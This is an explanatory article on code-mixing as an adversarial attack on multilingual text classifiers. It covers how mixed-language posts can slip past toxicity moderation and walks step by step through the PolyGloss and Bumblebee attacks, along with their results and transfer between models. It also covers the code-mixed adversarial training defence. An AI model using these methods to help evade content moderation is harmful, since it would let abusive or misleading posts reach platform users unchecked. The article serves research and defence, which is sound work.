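# Code-mixing as an adversarial perturbation: how mixed-language text affects toxicity and misinformation detection

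## How code-mixed text can mislead a language classifier

Code-mixing is the use of words or phrases from two or more languages within one sentence. It is common in speech and online writing wherever many people share two languages, as Hindi and English speakers do across much of India. For example, "The film was *paise ki barbadi*" uses the Hindi for "a waste of money". A reader who knows both languages can easily understand the sentence, but a text classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as toxic and non-toxic, may score it quite differently from its all-English version. Social media platforms use classifiers to choose which posts to hide, remove or send to a human moderator, so code-mixing may lead them to leave up a post that breaks the rules or take down a harmless one.

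### Two languages in one sentence

Linguists call the language that supplies a mixed sentence's grammar the matrix language, and the language of the inserted words the embedded language. In the film sentence, English is the matrix language because it provides the subject, the verb and the word order, while Hindi fills the slot after "was". Srivastava and Singh (2021), in *Challenges and Considerations with Code-Mixed NLP for Multilingual Societies*, give the reverse example of a Hindi sentence with two embedded English words, "Hamare paas fully autonomous vaahan hai" ("We have a fully autonomous vehicle").

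Researchers disagree about how to define "code-mixing" and "code-switching". Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, reserve "code-switching" for a change of language between sentences, as do Tan and Joty (2021), in *Code-Mixing on Sesame Street*. Srivastava and Singh treat the terms as synonyms. *A Survey of Code-switched Speech and Language Processing* (2019) defines them separately but then uses them interchangeably, and cautions that mixing is not always distinct from ordinary borrowing. For example, "film" is now also a Hindi word. The same survey cites an estimate that about 3.5% of tweets contain code-switching.

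Inconsistent spelling also makes code-mixed text harder to classify. Many people type Hindi, Urdu, Tamil or Nepali in Latin letters, and this romanised text has no standard spelling. The Urdu word for "what" appears as *kia*, *kya* or *keeya*, according to *Low-Resource Transliteration for Roman-Urdu and Urdu Using Transformer-Based Models* (2025). *Bollyrics* (2020), a paper on a lyrics generator for romanised Hindi, counts 64 ways to write the three-word sentence "ye jaruri hai" ("it is necessary"). *LipiMix* (Sapkota, Giri and colleagues, 2026), based on YouTube and Facebook comments, lists 92,762 spellings of 15,651 Nepali words, about six for each.

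### From a sentence to a decision

Much of the research on mixed text concerns multilingual encoders, usually Google's mBERT and Facebook's XLM-R. These are neural networks, trained on about a hundred languages, that turn text into lists of numbers. An encoder works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary (250,000 tokens for XLM-R). A frequent English word is usually a single token, while a word that isn't in the vocabulary breaks into several. *Code-Mix Sentiment Analysis on Hinglish Tweets* (2026) shows that mBERT's tokenizer splits the romanised Hindi *likhna* ("to write") into *li*, *kh* and *na*.

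In pretraining, developers hide some of the tokens in a text and train the network to predict them. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, did this for XLM-R with 2.5 terabytes of web text, which they had sorted by language with automatic language identification. Some mixed pages must have remained, but the model mostly learned from one language at a time. The data included 300.8 gibibytes of English, 20.2 of Hindi in its own script and 0.5 of romanised Hindi, about 600 times less than English. Sheth, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions*, say that multilingual models do worse on mixed text mainly because their pretraining data contains so little of it.

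Developers then fine-tune the encoder by adding a small output layer and training the network on labelled examples, such as posts that annotators have marked as hateful or not. Labels are expensive and scarce outside English, so developers often use English labels alone and count on the encoder to represent a Hindi sentence much as it represents the English equivalent. How well this works is easiest to see on a task unrelated to toxicity, natural language inference (NLI), which involves deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. "She watched the film twice" entails "She has seen the film", contradicts "She has never seen the film" and is neutral towards "She liked the film". After fine-tuning on English examples only, the larger XLM-R got 89.1% of English test items right, 76.9% of Hindi ones and 73.8% of Urdu ones, where guessing would give about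 a third. Transfer is less consistent for hate speech. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), a study of classifiers trained in each of 14 languages and tested in the others, starts from the observation that such transfer is uneven.

The finished classifier computes a score for each text, usually between 0 and 1, and the platform has to turn that number into an action. The simplest rule flags everything above a threshold. Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, use a rule with two cut-offs, closer to how platforms work:

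- allow the post if its score is below the lower cut-off;
- flag it if its score is above the upper one;
- send it to a human reviewer otherwise.

### Where mixing interferes

Mixing can upset this chain at the tokens, at the words on which the classifier has learned to lean, and at the threshold.

The first possible problem is how the text is split into tokens. *Barbadi* probably reaches the encoder as several fragments, and even if each is familiar from other words, the network has seldom seen them in that order next to English. How much this hurts is disputed. *Code-Mix Sentiment Analysis on Hinglish Tweets* counts the splitting as an advantage, because two spellings of one word can share pieces. Sapkota and colleagues have evidence that points the other way. They trained two models to convert romanised Nepali–English comments into the Nepali script, one using subword tokens and the other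 using single bytes, which avoid badly placed splits. With the same training data, the subword model got 37.2% of words wrong and the byte model 23.2%. They call subword splitting a plausible cause of the gap but did not isolate its effect. Their task also requires every letter to be right, whereas a classifier needs only the gist, so splitting could well harm classification less.

A classifier can reach the right label for a poor reason, by reacting to particular English words more than to what the sentence means. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) reports that classifiers trained on English represented the name "Spielberg" as similar to words of praise for films, and the names of groups often targeted by abuse as similar to offensive words. If a writer puts the word such a classifier relies on into Hindi, the classifier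 loses its evidence against the post. It can also flag a harmless post if the writer keeps an English word that it links with abuse but puts the context that made the word innocent into Hindi.

Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) looked for this reliance directly in Hindi–English text in *Neither Here Nor There*. In every encoder they examined, English tokens carried substantially more weight than Hindi ones. They also tested whether the encoders could pick a sentence's counterpart out of eleven candidates. Given an English sentence, mBERT picked the Hindi translation 75% of the time and the code-mixed version 55% of the time. Given a Hindi sentence, it picked the code-mixed version only 26% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. These figures come from the network's last layer, which is the one classifiers usually use. On their second measure, mean retrieval, XLM-R scored between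 66% and 69% for all the language pairs, so the information that links mixed text to its two languages may be present in the network but weak in the last layer.

The matrix language probably matters too. Sheth and colleagues cite work on large language models in which foreign words inside English text lowered performance, while English words inside other languages often raised it. That would make "The film was paise ki barbadi" harder to classify than a Hindi sentence with a few English nouns. Some words also exist in both languages with different meanings. *Bollyrics* gives the example of *main*, which means "I" in romanised Hindi but is an unrelated word in English.

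The threshold is the last weak point. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues used 738 English examples to choose two cut-offs, 0.031 and 0.80, that sent the fewest posts to reviewers while letting through at most 5% of hateful posts and flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. Those error limits may not hold for text whose scores are distributed differently, and language alone can shift scores substantially. In *Toxic Bias* (2023), Nogara, Pierri and colleagues used Perspective API, Google's toxicity-scoring service, to score German tweets about vaccines and English translations of the same tweets. The median score was 0.132 for the German and 0.012 for the English. With a common threshold, moderation would flag on average four times as many tweets in German.

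The operator can correct this kind of shift in scores by moving the threshold, as long as harmful posts still score above harmless ones. If mixing causes some harmless posts to score above harmful ones, no threshold can fully separate the two groups.

### When a change counts as adversarial

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to make a model err, that leaves the meaning intact for the intended reader. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, put the idea formally. The attacker starts from a text that the model labels correctly and looks for a changed text that meets a goal, usually a wrong label, and also satisfies a set of constraints. For code-mixing the essential constraint is meaning, and it needs a named reader. Write *F* for the classifier, *x* for the original text, *y* for its correct label, *x′* for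 the mixed version and *m*ᵣ(*x*) for what reader *r* takes *x* to mean. Then *x′* is adversarial for *F* and *r* when

*F*(*x*) = *y*,  *F*(*x′*) ≠ *y*,  and *m*ᵣ(*x′*) = *m*ᵣ(*x*).

Requiring an attack to preserve meaning can greatly reduce its success rate. Morris and colleagues asked people whether two well-known attacks, which swap English words for synonyms, had preserved the meaning of the original. The attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70 on a scale from 1 to 5, below the required score of 4. When the researchers tightened the constraints on one of these attacks so that its output satisfied human judges better, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. A code-mixing attack that mistranslates words can likewise appear successful because it changes the meaning of the text.

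Any English speaker can judge whether replacing a word with an English synonym preserves a sentence's meaning. Judging "The film was paise ki barbadi" takes a bilingual, because a reader without Hindi misses the main point and a reader without English misses the rest. Even bilinguals slow down slightly when the language changes. *Language-Switching Cost in Chinese-English Bilingual Reading Comprehension* (Chen and Christianson, 2026) reviews eye-tracking work in which bilinguals looked longer at a word that followed a switch. *Language Contact in Bilingual Brains* notes that this delay is smaller in people who mix languages habitually. Switching does not seem to stop bilinguals from taking in the content. In one experiment that Chen and Christianson describe, Spanish–Basque bilinguals recalled speech that alternated between the languages just as well as they recalled speech in one language,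 though the switches fell between sentences.

This need for a second language separates code-mixing from the misspelling attack, in which someone writes "m0ney" and relies on readers to correct it. Any reader of English can make that correction, and often a spell-checker can too, but neither can correct *barbadi* this way because it isn't a misspelled English word. Code-mixing also differs from full translation, which suits a reader who knows only the target language. Software can identify the language of a translated text, and the platform's operator can set a separate threshold for it, as one might for German, but a mixed sentence has no single language on which to base that threshold.

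Code-mixing can be natural, random or adversarial. People produce natural code-mixing when they write to each other, and it follows habits. Gupta and colleagues describe two that linguists have proposed as rules: speakers switch where the word orders of both languages line up, and they do not switch between the root of a word and its ending. A program produces random code-mixing by replacing words or phrases at arbitrary points. To produce adversarial code-mixing, a program tries many mixed versions of a sentence and keeps one that makes a given model fail. This search can be a black-box attack, meaning that it needs only the model's outputs.

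In Tan and Joty's 2021 attacks on NLI models, random mixing lowered the larger XLM-R's accuracy by about 5 percentage points, and adversarial mixing lowered it by about 72. The second figure is the worst result that a search could find, so it should not be used to predict errors on ordinary bilingual posts, or on posts by users who mix languages to avoid moderation but cannot test hundreds of variants against the model.

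### Misses and false flags

Accuracy also hides the direction of an error. The miss rate is the share of harmful texts that a system lets through, and the false-flag rate is the share of harmless texts that it marks as harmful. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues write them as conditional probabilities:

miss rate = Pr(allow | hateful),  false-flag rate = Pr(flag | not hateful).

The miss rate is the share of harmful posts that a classifier misses, and the false-flag rate is the share of harmless posts it flags. Harmless posts are far more common on most platforms, so the same rate can produce very different numbers of errors. If 50 of 1,000 posts are harmful, a 10% miss rate means 5 missed posts, while a 10% false-flag rate means 95 wrongly flagged posts. Code-mixing can also move the two rates in opposite directions. If it lowers every post's score, misses rise and false flags fall, and a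 researcher who tests only harmful posts won't see the fall in false flags.

The following invented example shows both errors. Suppose a film site uses a very crude classifier, trained on English, to hide negative reviews, which stand in here for harmful text. The classifier starts each review at −1, adds 3 for "waste", adds 3 for "bad", subtracts 1 for "great" and ignores every other word. It converts the sum *z* into a score with the formula 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), and the site hides any review that scores above 0.5.

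| Review | Sum | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was a waste of money | 2 | 0.88 | hidden, correctly |
| The film was paise ki barbadi | −1 | 0.27 | shown: a miss |
| The film was great, after the interval even better | −2 | 0.12 | shown, correctly |
| The film was great, interval ke bad even better | 1 | 0.73 | hidden: a false flag |

*Ke bad*, more often spelt *ke baad*, is Hindi for "after". Mixing removed the only word that counted against the review in the second row, and added a word that only looks English in the fourth. A real encoder weighs each word in context and might well get both right, but the toy is realistic in one respect. It scores the favourable mixed review higher than the mixed complaint, so no single threshold separates them correctly. With the cut-offs of 0.031 and 0.80, both would go to a human reviewer, who would need to know Hindi.

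## The 2021 attacks on multilingual inference models

Tan and Joty introduced code-mixing as an attack in June 2021 at NAACL, a language technology conference. They wrote two programs, PolyGloss and Bumblebee, that take English sentence pairs from a natural language inference (NLI) test and translate parts of them into other languages until a multilingual encoder mislabels the pair. PolyGloss replaces single words, and Bumblebee replaces phrases. As far as they knew, these were the first adversarial attacks to use more than one language.

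### What the search maximises

Both programs start from a sentence pair *x*, its correct label *y* and a target model *M*. Write *X* for the set of mixed versions that a program can make from *x*. The aim is to find

*x′* = arg max *L*(*y*, *M*(*c*)) over all *c* in *X*,

the version with the highest loss. The loss *L* measures how far the model's prediction is from the correct label. For a classifier it is normally −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to that label, so it is 0.11 when *p* is 0.9 and 1.61 when *p* is 0.2. With three labels, any loss above ln 3 (about 1.10) means that the model is wrong, because *p* is then below a third and some other label must have more than a third.

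The loss rises gradually, so the program can detect a useful replacement long before the label changes. The formula does not ensure that replacements preserve the meaning. That depends entirely on which versions go into *X*, and the two programs fill *X* differently.

### How PolyGloss and Bumblebee work

PolyGloss looks up each English word in bilingual dictionaries and collects its equivalents in the embedded languages. Many of these will be wrong for the sentence, because a dictionary lists every sense of a word. For "light", a French dictionary gives both *léger* (not heavy) and *lumière* (the light of a lamp). The program therefore translates the whole sentence and discards any equivalent that doesn't occur in the translation. "She carried a light bag" becomes "Elle portait un sac léger", so the program keeps only *léger*. This filter needs only a translation, which makes it easy to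 extend to languages that lack dictionaries with labelled word senses.

A beam search then works through the sentence word by word. At each word, the program tries the remaining equivalents, obtains the model's loss for each resulting sentence, and keeps the versions with the highest losses. Tan and Joty set the beam width, which is the number of versions kept, to 1 in their main experiments. The program also records every version that caused the model to make an error and returns the two with the highest and lowest loss, since the one with the lowest loss often has fewer changes. One result is "He vardı yedi hermanas and no brothers in his family", with Turkish for "there was" and "seven" and Spanish for "sisters".

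Bumblebee avoids the dictionary, which has gaps, and borrows whole phrases, as bilinguals more often do. It has five steps:

1. Translate the English sentence into each embedded language, or use a human translation if the test set supplies one.
2. Align each translation with the English, which means matching the words that correspond.
3. Extract the matching phrases as candidate replacements.
4. Block some replacements that would break the grammar.
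5. Search for the highest loss, as PolyGloss does.

The fourth step applies a limited form of the equivalence constraint, the linguistic rule about matching word orders. The program blocks a replacement if the word before it is already in the same embedded language and the replacement would disrupt the phrase's syntax.

In one published example, the premise is "We didn't know where they were going" and the hypothesis is "We didn't know where the people were traveling to". XLM-R correctly labelled this pair as entailment. Bumblebee changed only the hypothesis, to "We didn't know where *les gens allaient*" (French for "the people were going"). XLM-R then labelled the pair as neutral, even though the hypothesis had kept its meaning.

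The word aligner in the second step used the smaller XLM-R, which was also one of the models attacked. The same pretrained network could therefore match phrases across languages well enough to build the attack, yet fail on the resulting sentences. That fits the evidence that such encoders hold more information about how languages correspond than their last layer makes available to a classifier.

### Results for each model

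Tan and Joty fine-tuned four encoders on 392,702 English sentence pairs. They then attacked these models on the English part of XNLI, a standard test with 5,010 sentence pairs and translations of each into 14 other languages.

The programs could change both sentences in a pair. As a control, Tan and Joty ran Bumblebee with randomly chosen replacements and averaged five runs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

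| Model | Unmixed text | Random mixing | Bumblebee |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R-large | 79.85 | 75.04 | 8.18 |
| XLM-R-base | 74.06 | 65.19 | 3.53 |
| mBERT | 65.66 | 59.17 | 4.45 |
| Unicoder | 73.69 | 65.55 | 3.61 |

The success rate is the share of the original accuracy that the attack removes. For XLM-R-large it is

(79.85 − 8.18) / 79.85 ≈ 0.898,

which Tan and Joty give as 89.75%.

The first column is a poor baseline, though, because it averages the model's accuracy over all 15 languages, including Swahili and Urdu, where it is weak, while every mixed sentence began as English. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) lists accuracies on the English test of 88.8% for XLM-R-large and 82.1% for mBERT. With those scores as the baseline, Bumblebee's success rate against XLM-R-large is almost unchanged, at about 91%, but the accuracy lost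 to random mixing rises from about 5 points to about 14 for XLM-R-large and from 6 to about 23 for mBERT. These figures are estimates, because the English scores come from other training runs, but random mixing clearly did more harm than the table suggests.

Tan and Joty treat the score under attack as a lower bound on how well a model would handle real code-mixed text. A pair counts as correct only if the search finds no version that the model misclassifies. An exhaustive search would therefore give the lowest accuracy possible for any choice among the same versions. But real posts may contain spellings and phrases that were never in *X*. The gap between the last two columns also suggests that the bound is very loose.

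Later work on large language models suggests that natural mixing is closer in effect to random mixing than to an adversarial search. In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) inserted Arabic, German, French or Chinese words into English versions of three tests, including XNLI, without searching for the most damaging replacements. They either replaced nouns in line with grammatical rules or replaced about 20% of words at random, and the two methods did similar damage. Llama 70B's score fell from 70% to 66 or 67% with the nouns and to 67 or 68% with the random words. The largest loss was 11 points, which occurred in two much smaller Llama models, one tested with random German words and the other with Arabic nouns.

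### Why more languages make failure easier to find

Tan and Joty had no suitable Swahili or Urdu dictionaries for PolyGloss, so they tested it on the other 13 XNLI languages, including English. They then machine-translated the test set into 18 more languages, for a total of 31.

| Model | 13 languages, no sense filter | 13 languages, filtered | 31 languages, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R-large | 6.06 | 28.28 | 8.76 |
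| XLM-R-base | 2.17 | 12.27 | 3.57 |
| mBERT | 2.15 | 9.24 | 3.11 |
| Unicoder | 1.99 | 11.33 | 3.73 |

PolyGloss does far more damage without the filter, possibly because some substitutions use the wrong word sense. If a bag becomes *lumière*, the sentence's meaning has changed and the model is hardly to blame for its error. Tan and Joty offer another explanation. The filter leaves only about one equivalent per language, so the filtered attack may have too few words to choose from. If so, adding languages should restore its strength even with the filter on, and it did, with XLM-R-large's score falling from 28.28% to 8.76%. Wrong senses may still have contributed to the unfiltered result, and the filter for the 18 added languages is less reliable because it also relied on machine translation.

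A rough calculation shows why the number of languages matters so much. Suppose eight words in a sentence each have one equivalent in every language. With 12 embedded languages, each word has 13 possible forms, so the sentence has 13⁸ versions, about 816 million. With 30 embedded languages, it has 31⁸, about 853 billion. A search of width 1 tries only about 8 × 12 = 96 versions with 12 languages and 8 × 30 = 240 with 30. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of fooling the model, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99⁹⁶, or 62%, with 12 languages and 1 − 0.99²⁴⁰, or 91%, with 30. This is only a rough model, because real attempts are not independent and the search builds on replacements that have already raised the loss.

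Tan and Joty used Bumblebee to measure the effect of adding embedded languages. With Swahili alone, the attack's success rate was 48.52%. Tripling the beam width raised it to only 49.67%, while adding French raised it to 69.09% and adding Spanish as well raised it to 75.73%.

Extra languages do much less harm when nobody is searching for the most damaging mix. Mohamed and colleagues mixed nouns from either two or four languages into MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Going from two languages to four changed no model's accuracy by more than two points. The models and tests differ from Tan and Joty's, but the contrast suggests that extra languages hurt mainly because they give an attacker's search more options.

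For a moderation system, the tests with one or two embedded languages are the most relevant, since few readers share more. Tan and Joty ran Bumblebee against XLM-R-base with many combinations, of which these are a selection:

| Languages mixed into English | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Romanian | 56.26 |
| Russian | 54.33 |
| French | 49.00 |
| Hindi | 48.62 |
| Swahili | 38.54 |
| Vietnamese | 36.32 |
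| Hindi and Urdu | 29.12 |
| Danish, German, Dutch and Swedish | 27.74 |
| Indonesian, Thai, Filipino and Vietnamese | 12.53 |

Mixing in a single language greatly reduces the model's accuracy, but it still gets a third to a half of the pairs right, compared with 3.53% when the program can draw on 14 languages. The model was generally more accurate with languages that were common in its pretraining data. Two exceptions are Vietnamese, which had 137 gigabytes of text but the worst score of any single language, and Afrikaans, which had only 1.3 gigabytes but scored 49.30%, slightly above French. Tan and Joty suggest that Afrikaans benefits from the many related languages in the data.

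The grammar rule, called the equivalence constraint, also limits the attack. In the 13-language test, Bumblebee reduced XLM-R-large's accuracy to 11.31% with the constraint and to 5.22% without it. Of the three smaller models, mBERT was the most robust with the constraint and the least robust without it, so it seems especially sensitive to broken word order.

### Hindi in two scripts

In the main experiments, Tan and Joty kept each language in its own script because romanised spelling varies and they did not want to penalise the models unfairly. They ran a separate English–Hindi test in which they converted the Hindi candidates to Latin letters with transliteration dictionaries.

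Under attack, XLM-R-large classified 61.35% of pairs correctly when the Hindi was in Devanagari, its usual script, and 41.97% when it was in Latin letters. The same change of script lowered accuracy from 48.62% to 30.01% for XLM-R-base, from 49.34% to 30.00% for Unicoder and from 37.70% to 23.41% for mBERT. XLM-R's pretraining data included some Hindi in Latin letters, but evidently too little to eliminate the difference.

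This result comes closest of all the attack results to the way many Indian users write. The test had no random control, so it can't separate the ordinary difficulty of romanised Hindi from the extra errors caused by the search. The dictionary spellings may also be more regular than the ones people type.

### The word-overlap explanation

A model can do fairly well at NLI by checking how many words the two sentences share, while making little use of their meaning. Mixing removes shared words, and Tan and Joty think this explains much of the damage. They took the idea from *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019), in which K, Wang and colleagues trained small bilingual versions of BERT. Some of these models paired another language with "Fake-English", which is English with every character shifted to a different code so that it shares no word pieces with the other language.

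K and colleagues fine-tuned the Fake-English models on Fake-English sentence pairs. The Spanish version got 78.5% right when both sentences were in Fake-English and 70.9% when both were in Spanish, but only 57.9% when the premise was in Fake-English and the hypothesis in Spanish. The Hindi version got 79.3%, 59.6% and 45.7% on the corresponding tests. K and colleagues suggested word matching as one possible explanation and left it for others to test.

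Tan and Joty found some further support in tests on XQuAD, a question-answering dataset. A model has to find the answer to a question in a passage, which it can often do by looking for the question's words. Bumblebee changed only the question. XLM-R-large's F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping answers, fell from 75.64 to 35.32, and its share of exactly correct answers fell from 61.39% to 22.52%. XLM-R-base's F1 score fell from 68.90 to 17.95, and mBERT's fell from 64.66 to 20.66.

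The account fits some of the NLI errors better than others. Artetxe and colleagues point out that translators had worked on XNLI's premises and hypotheses separately, which reduced the number of shared words. XLM-R chose entailment for 27.0% of the translated pairs, although a third were entailments, and it chose neutral too often. Lost overlap should therefore push a model from entailment towards neutral, as happened with *les gens allaient*.

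Tan and Joty, however, cite changes from contradiction to entailment as evidence for the same account. In one example, the premise mentions two or three aircraft arriving in a week and the hypothesis is "There are never any aircraft arriving". Bumblebee put the opening of the premise into Russian and Swahili and changed the hypothesis to "从来没有 aircraft arriving", where the Chinese means "there have never been". This left the words that match the premise in English but removed the English "never". Artetxe and colleagues found that NLI models also rely on negative words, so the loss of "never" seems a better explanation here.

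Word overlap also looks too weak to explain the size of the effect. Tan and Joty tested XLM-R-base on pairs with the premise in one language and the hypothesis in another, without any adversarial search. Few words can match in such pairs, yet accuracy fell only from 74.06% to 66.09%. Bumblebee reduced the same model's accuracy to 3.53%, so most of the damage must come from something else that its search exploits.

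There is little evidence from newer models. *Evaluating Multilingual and Code-Switched Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, 2025) tested six large language models on premises and hypotheses in different languages and concluded that this did not lower accuracy. Most of the models scored close to the one-third accuracy expected from guessing, so their scores had little room to fall. The best model, Fanar-9B, got 65.1% right when both sentences were in English and between about 43% and 59% when only the premise was in English.

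### From the test set to a platform

Tan and Joty call their attacks black-box, but each attempt requires the model's loss, and therefore the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Birshert and Artemova (2021) ran a similar attack on dialogue systems in *Call Larisa Ivanovna* and called it "grey-box" for this reason. An ordinary user of a social media platform doesn't have this access and sees at most whether a post stays up. The user therefore can't tell when a replacement lowers the toxicity score but not below the threshold, and each attempt is another post that may bring a penalty.

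Someone who has a copy of the model faces no such obstacle. On eight graphics processors, Bumblebee processed all 5,010 pairs with 14 embedded languages in 60 to 90 minutes, about one second per pair. They could also prepare sentences on one model and use them against another. Tan and Joty tried this with a second version of XLM-R-base, which they had trained on translated examples as well as English ones. It got 77.25% of unmixed pairs right, but only 29.44% of the adversarial pairs that Bumblebee had built for the first version. A direct attack did more damage, reducing its accuracy to 7.04%. Both versions started from the same pretrained encoder, so a platform's own model might well be harder to fool.

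Readers also have to understand the sentence. "He vardı yedi hermanas" requires English, Turkish and Spanish, and other PolyGloss sentences combine Greek, Arabic and German. Under the definition of an adversarial perturbation given earlier, these attacks succeed only if the reader knows all the languages involved. An attacker who wants a large audience therefore has to embed only one language, which succeeds much less often.

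The mixed sentences may not keep their original meaning, even for a reader who knows the languages involved. Tan and Joty acknowledge that they cannot guarantee it, because of errors in word alignment, and they report no test in which bilinguals judged the results. They found that the aligner often matched "the" with the Chinese 的, which marks possession. In a worse case, from their Vietnamese examples, the hypothesis "The lending fund doesn't get all the interest in some cases" was given the phrase *sự quan tâm*, which means interest in the sense of attention or concern. A translator who saw that sentence without its premise could easily have made this choice. NLI is particularly sensitive to such errors, because a small change in one sentence can alter the correct label. Some of the attacks' apparent successes are therefore probably not model errors, though nobody has counted them.

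Tan and Joty discuss toxicity and misinformation detection only as an implication of their work and tested neither kind of system. They write that malicious users could use such attacks to evade detection, and they worry that better defences could help censors. A toxicity classifier usually judges a single text, so code-mixing cannot fool it by stopping words from matching those in a premise. Fact-checking is closer to NLI because it compares a claim with evidence. The attacker's goal also differs. Bumblebee succeeded if the model chose either of two wrong labels, while someone evading moderation needs the model to score a harmful post as harmless.

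Birshert and Artemova's experiment is closer to moderation in one respect, because part of it required models to give each sentence a single label. The models had to recognise what a user wanted from a flight-booking assistant, and the attack mixed in one language at a time, as in "what *sind die* flights from las vegas to ontario". For models trained on all seven languages in the dataset, replacing words lowered accuracy on this task from 98% to 88%, and replacing phrases lowered it to 95%. For models trained only on English, accuracy fell from 92% to 77% with word replacement and 80% with phrase replacement. Performance fell much further when the models also had to extract every detail of the request, such as the cities and dates. The word-level attack reduced the share of sentences that the multilingually trained models got entirely right from 83% to 14%. Abusive posts could be easier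 to disguise than flight requests, which use a narrow vocabulary and may still reveal what the user wants through one unreplaced word, such as "flights".

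## Training on code-mixed text as a defence

A common defence against adversarial attacks is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model, add the sentences that fooled it to the training data with the correct labels, and train again. This would be slow for code-mixing. At the speed Bumblebee attacked the test set, eight graphics processors would take three to five days to make one pass over the 392,702 training pairs, and developers would have to repeat the pass as the model changed. Tan and Joty proposed a faster version, code-mixed adversarial training (CAT), which mixes sentences at random instead of searching for the most damaging mix.

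### How the training works

CAT takes only one thing from the attacks, an estimate of which languages do the most damage. If the successful attacks contain *l*ᵢ replacements from language *i*, that language's share is

*f*ᵢ = *l*ᵢ / (*l*₁ + *l*₂ + … ).

CAT draws languages in these proportions. If 300 of 3,000 replacements were in Swahili, it would pick Swahili 10% of the time. Tan and Joty took the counts from their attacks on the test set, so the defence had some advance knowledge of which languages the attack favoured, though not of the sentences. For each training pair, CAT then goes through four steps:

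1. Draw *n* languages for each sentence.
2. Translate the sentence into those languages, align it and extract matching phrases, as Bumblebee does.
3. Go through the English sentence and replace each phrase with probability *ρ*.
4. Repeat the third step to get *k* mixed versions, and add them to the original pair under the same label.

Tan and Joty set *n* to 2, *k* to 9 and *ρ* to 0.5, which leaves about half the phrases in English. One training sentence is "Not much has *sich innerhalb des Jahrzehnts verändert*", which ends with the German for "changed within the decade".

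Alignment is the step that takes the most computation. CAT aligns a sentence with two translations instead of fourteen and uses the result for all nine versions, without computing the model's loss on any of them. The training itself takes no longer than usual. The undefended model went through the English pairs ten times, while the CAT model went once through a set ten times as large. At 64 pairs per step, both took about 61,000 steps.

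The drawback is that many of the random mixtures would never have fooled the model. Tan and Joty try to compensate by training the model on ten different versions of each pair instead of the same version ten times.

### Results against other training methods

Tan and Joty compared four ways of fine-tuning XLM-R-base. The first used only English pairs. The second added unmixed translations of each pair into the languages CAT had sampled for it. The third was domain-adversarial training, which normally adds a second output that predicts a text's source (here, its language) and trains the encoder to make that prediction fail. The fourth was CAT.

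The table gives accuracy in per cent. The "old" adversaries are the mixed sentences that Bumblebee built against the English-only model. For the "fresh" attacks, Bumblebee ran again against each model.

| Test | English only | Translated data | Domain-adversarial | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmixed text, all 15 languages | 74.06 | 77.25 | 51.86 | 77.10 |
| Premise and hypothesis in different languages | 66.09 | 72.01 | 35.10 | 75.46 |
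| Old adversaries | 3.53 | 29.44 | 33.45 | 50.21 |
| Fresh attack, Swahili | 38.54 | 50.53 | 16.02 | 58.58 |
| Fresh attack, Hindi and Urdu | 29.12 | 40.63 | 17.52 | 48.20 |
| Fresh attack, all XNLI languages | 3.53 | 7.04 | 6.54 | 12.63 |
| Fresh attack, Filipino | 36.96 | 44.37 | 12.05 | 49.14 |
| Fresh attack, Indonesian and Filipino | 24.83 | 33.23 | 7.06 | 38.16 |

The most useful comparison for CAT is training on the same translations unmixed. The two methods perform about equally well on ordinary text. Against the fresh Hindi and Urdu attack, training on the translations alone raised accuracy from 29.12% to 40.63%, and mixing them raised it to 48.20%. So about three-fifths of CAT's improvement seems to come from having training examples in other languages, and the rest from mixing.

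Training on mixed text also helped when the premise and hypothesis were in different languages. The CAT model scored 1.64 points lower on these pairs than on unmixed text, compared with drops of 5.24 points for the model trained on translated data and 7.97 for the model trained only on English. Tan and Joty conclude that the CAT model depends less on words that the two sentences share. A simpler explanation may be that CAT drew languages separately for each sentence, so the model was trained on many such pairs.

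The Filipino and Indonesian results are encouraging because none of the models had training examples in either language. CAT still beat English-only training by 12 or 13 points and training on translated data by about 5, so the model must have learnt something that carries over to other languages.

The defence is far from complete, however. The CAT model got fewer than half the pairs right when the attack used Hindi and Urdu, and about one in eight when it used all the XNLI languages. Tan and Joty didn't test the model on code-mixed sentences written by people, or on romanised Hindi, which had done much more damage to the undefended models than Devanagari had.

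### Old and fresh adversaries

The CAT model got 50.21% of the old adversaries right but only 12.63% of the fresh ones, although the attack and the available languages were the same. Models with different weights make their worst errors on different mixtures, so sentences that Bumblebee built for one model are less effective against another, while a new search finds the mixtures that the second model handles worst.

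Developers who test a new model on saved adversarial sentences will therefore tend to overrate it. For example, domain-adversarial training scored 33.45% on the saved sentences, against 29.44% for translated data. But its accuracy on ordinary text had collapsed, and a new Swahili attack reduced it to 16.02%, less than half the score of the model with no defence.

The same gap hinders an attacker who has to prepare sentences on a substitute model, but some sentences still transfer. Even the CAT model failed on half of the old adversaries, though some of those failures would have occurred without mixing. Retraining would make some of an attacker's sentences ineffective, but the attacker could test them and keep those that still worked.

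### Evidence from the model's representations

Tan and Joty think CAT works by making the encoder represent a sentence similarly whatever its language. To check this, they ran every XNLI sentence through the models and plotted the vector each model computes just before it chooses a label. They used t-SNE, which turns each vector into a point on a flat map and is designed to keep close neighbours together. Chinese, Hindi, Thai and Urdu sentences formed separate clusters in the plot for the English-only model, but the languages were much harder to tell apart in the plot for the CAT model.

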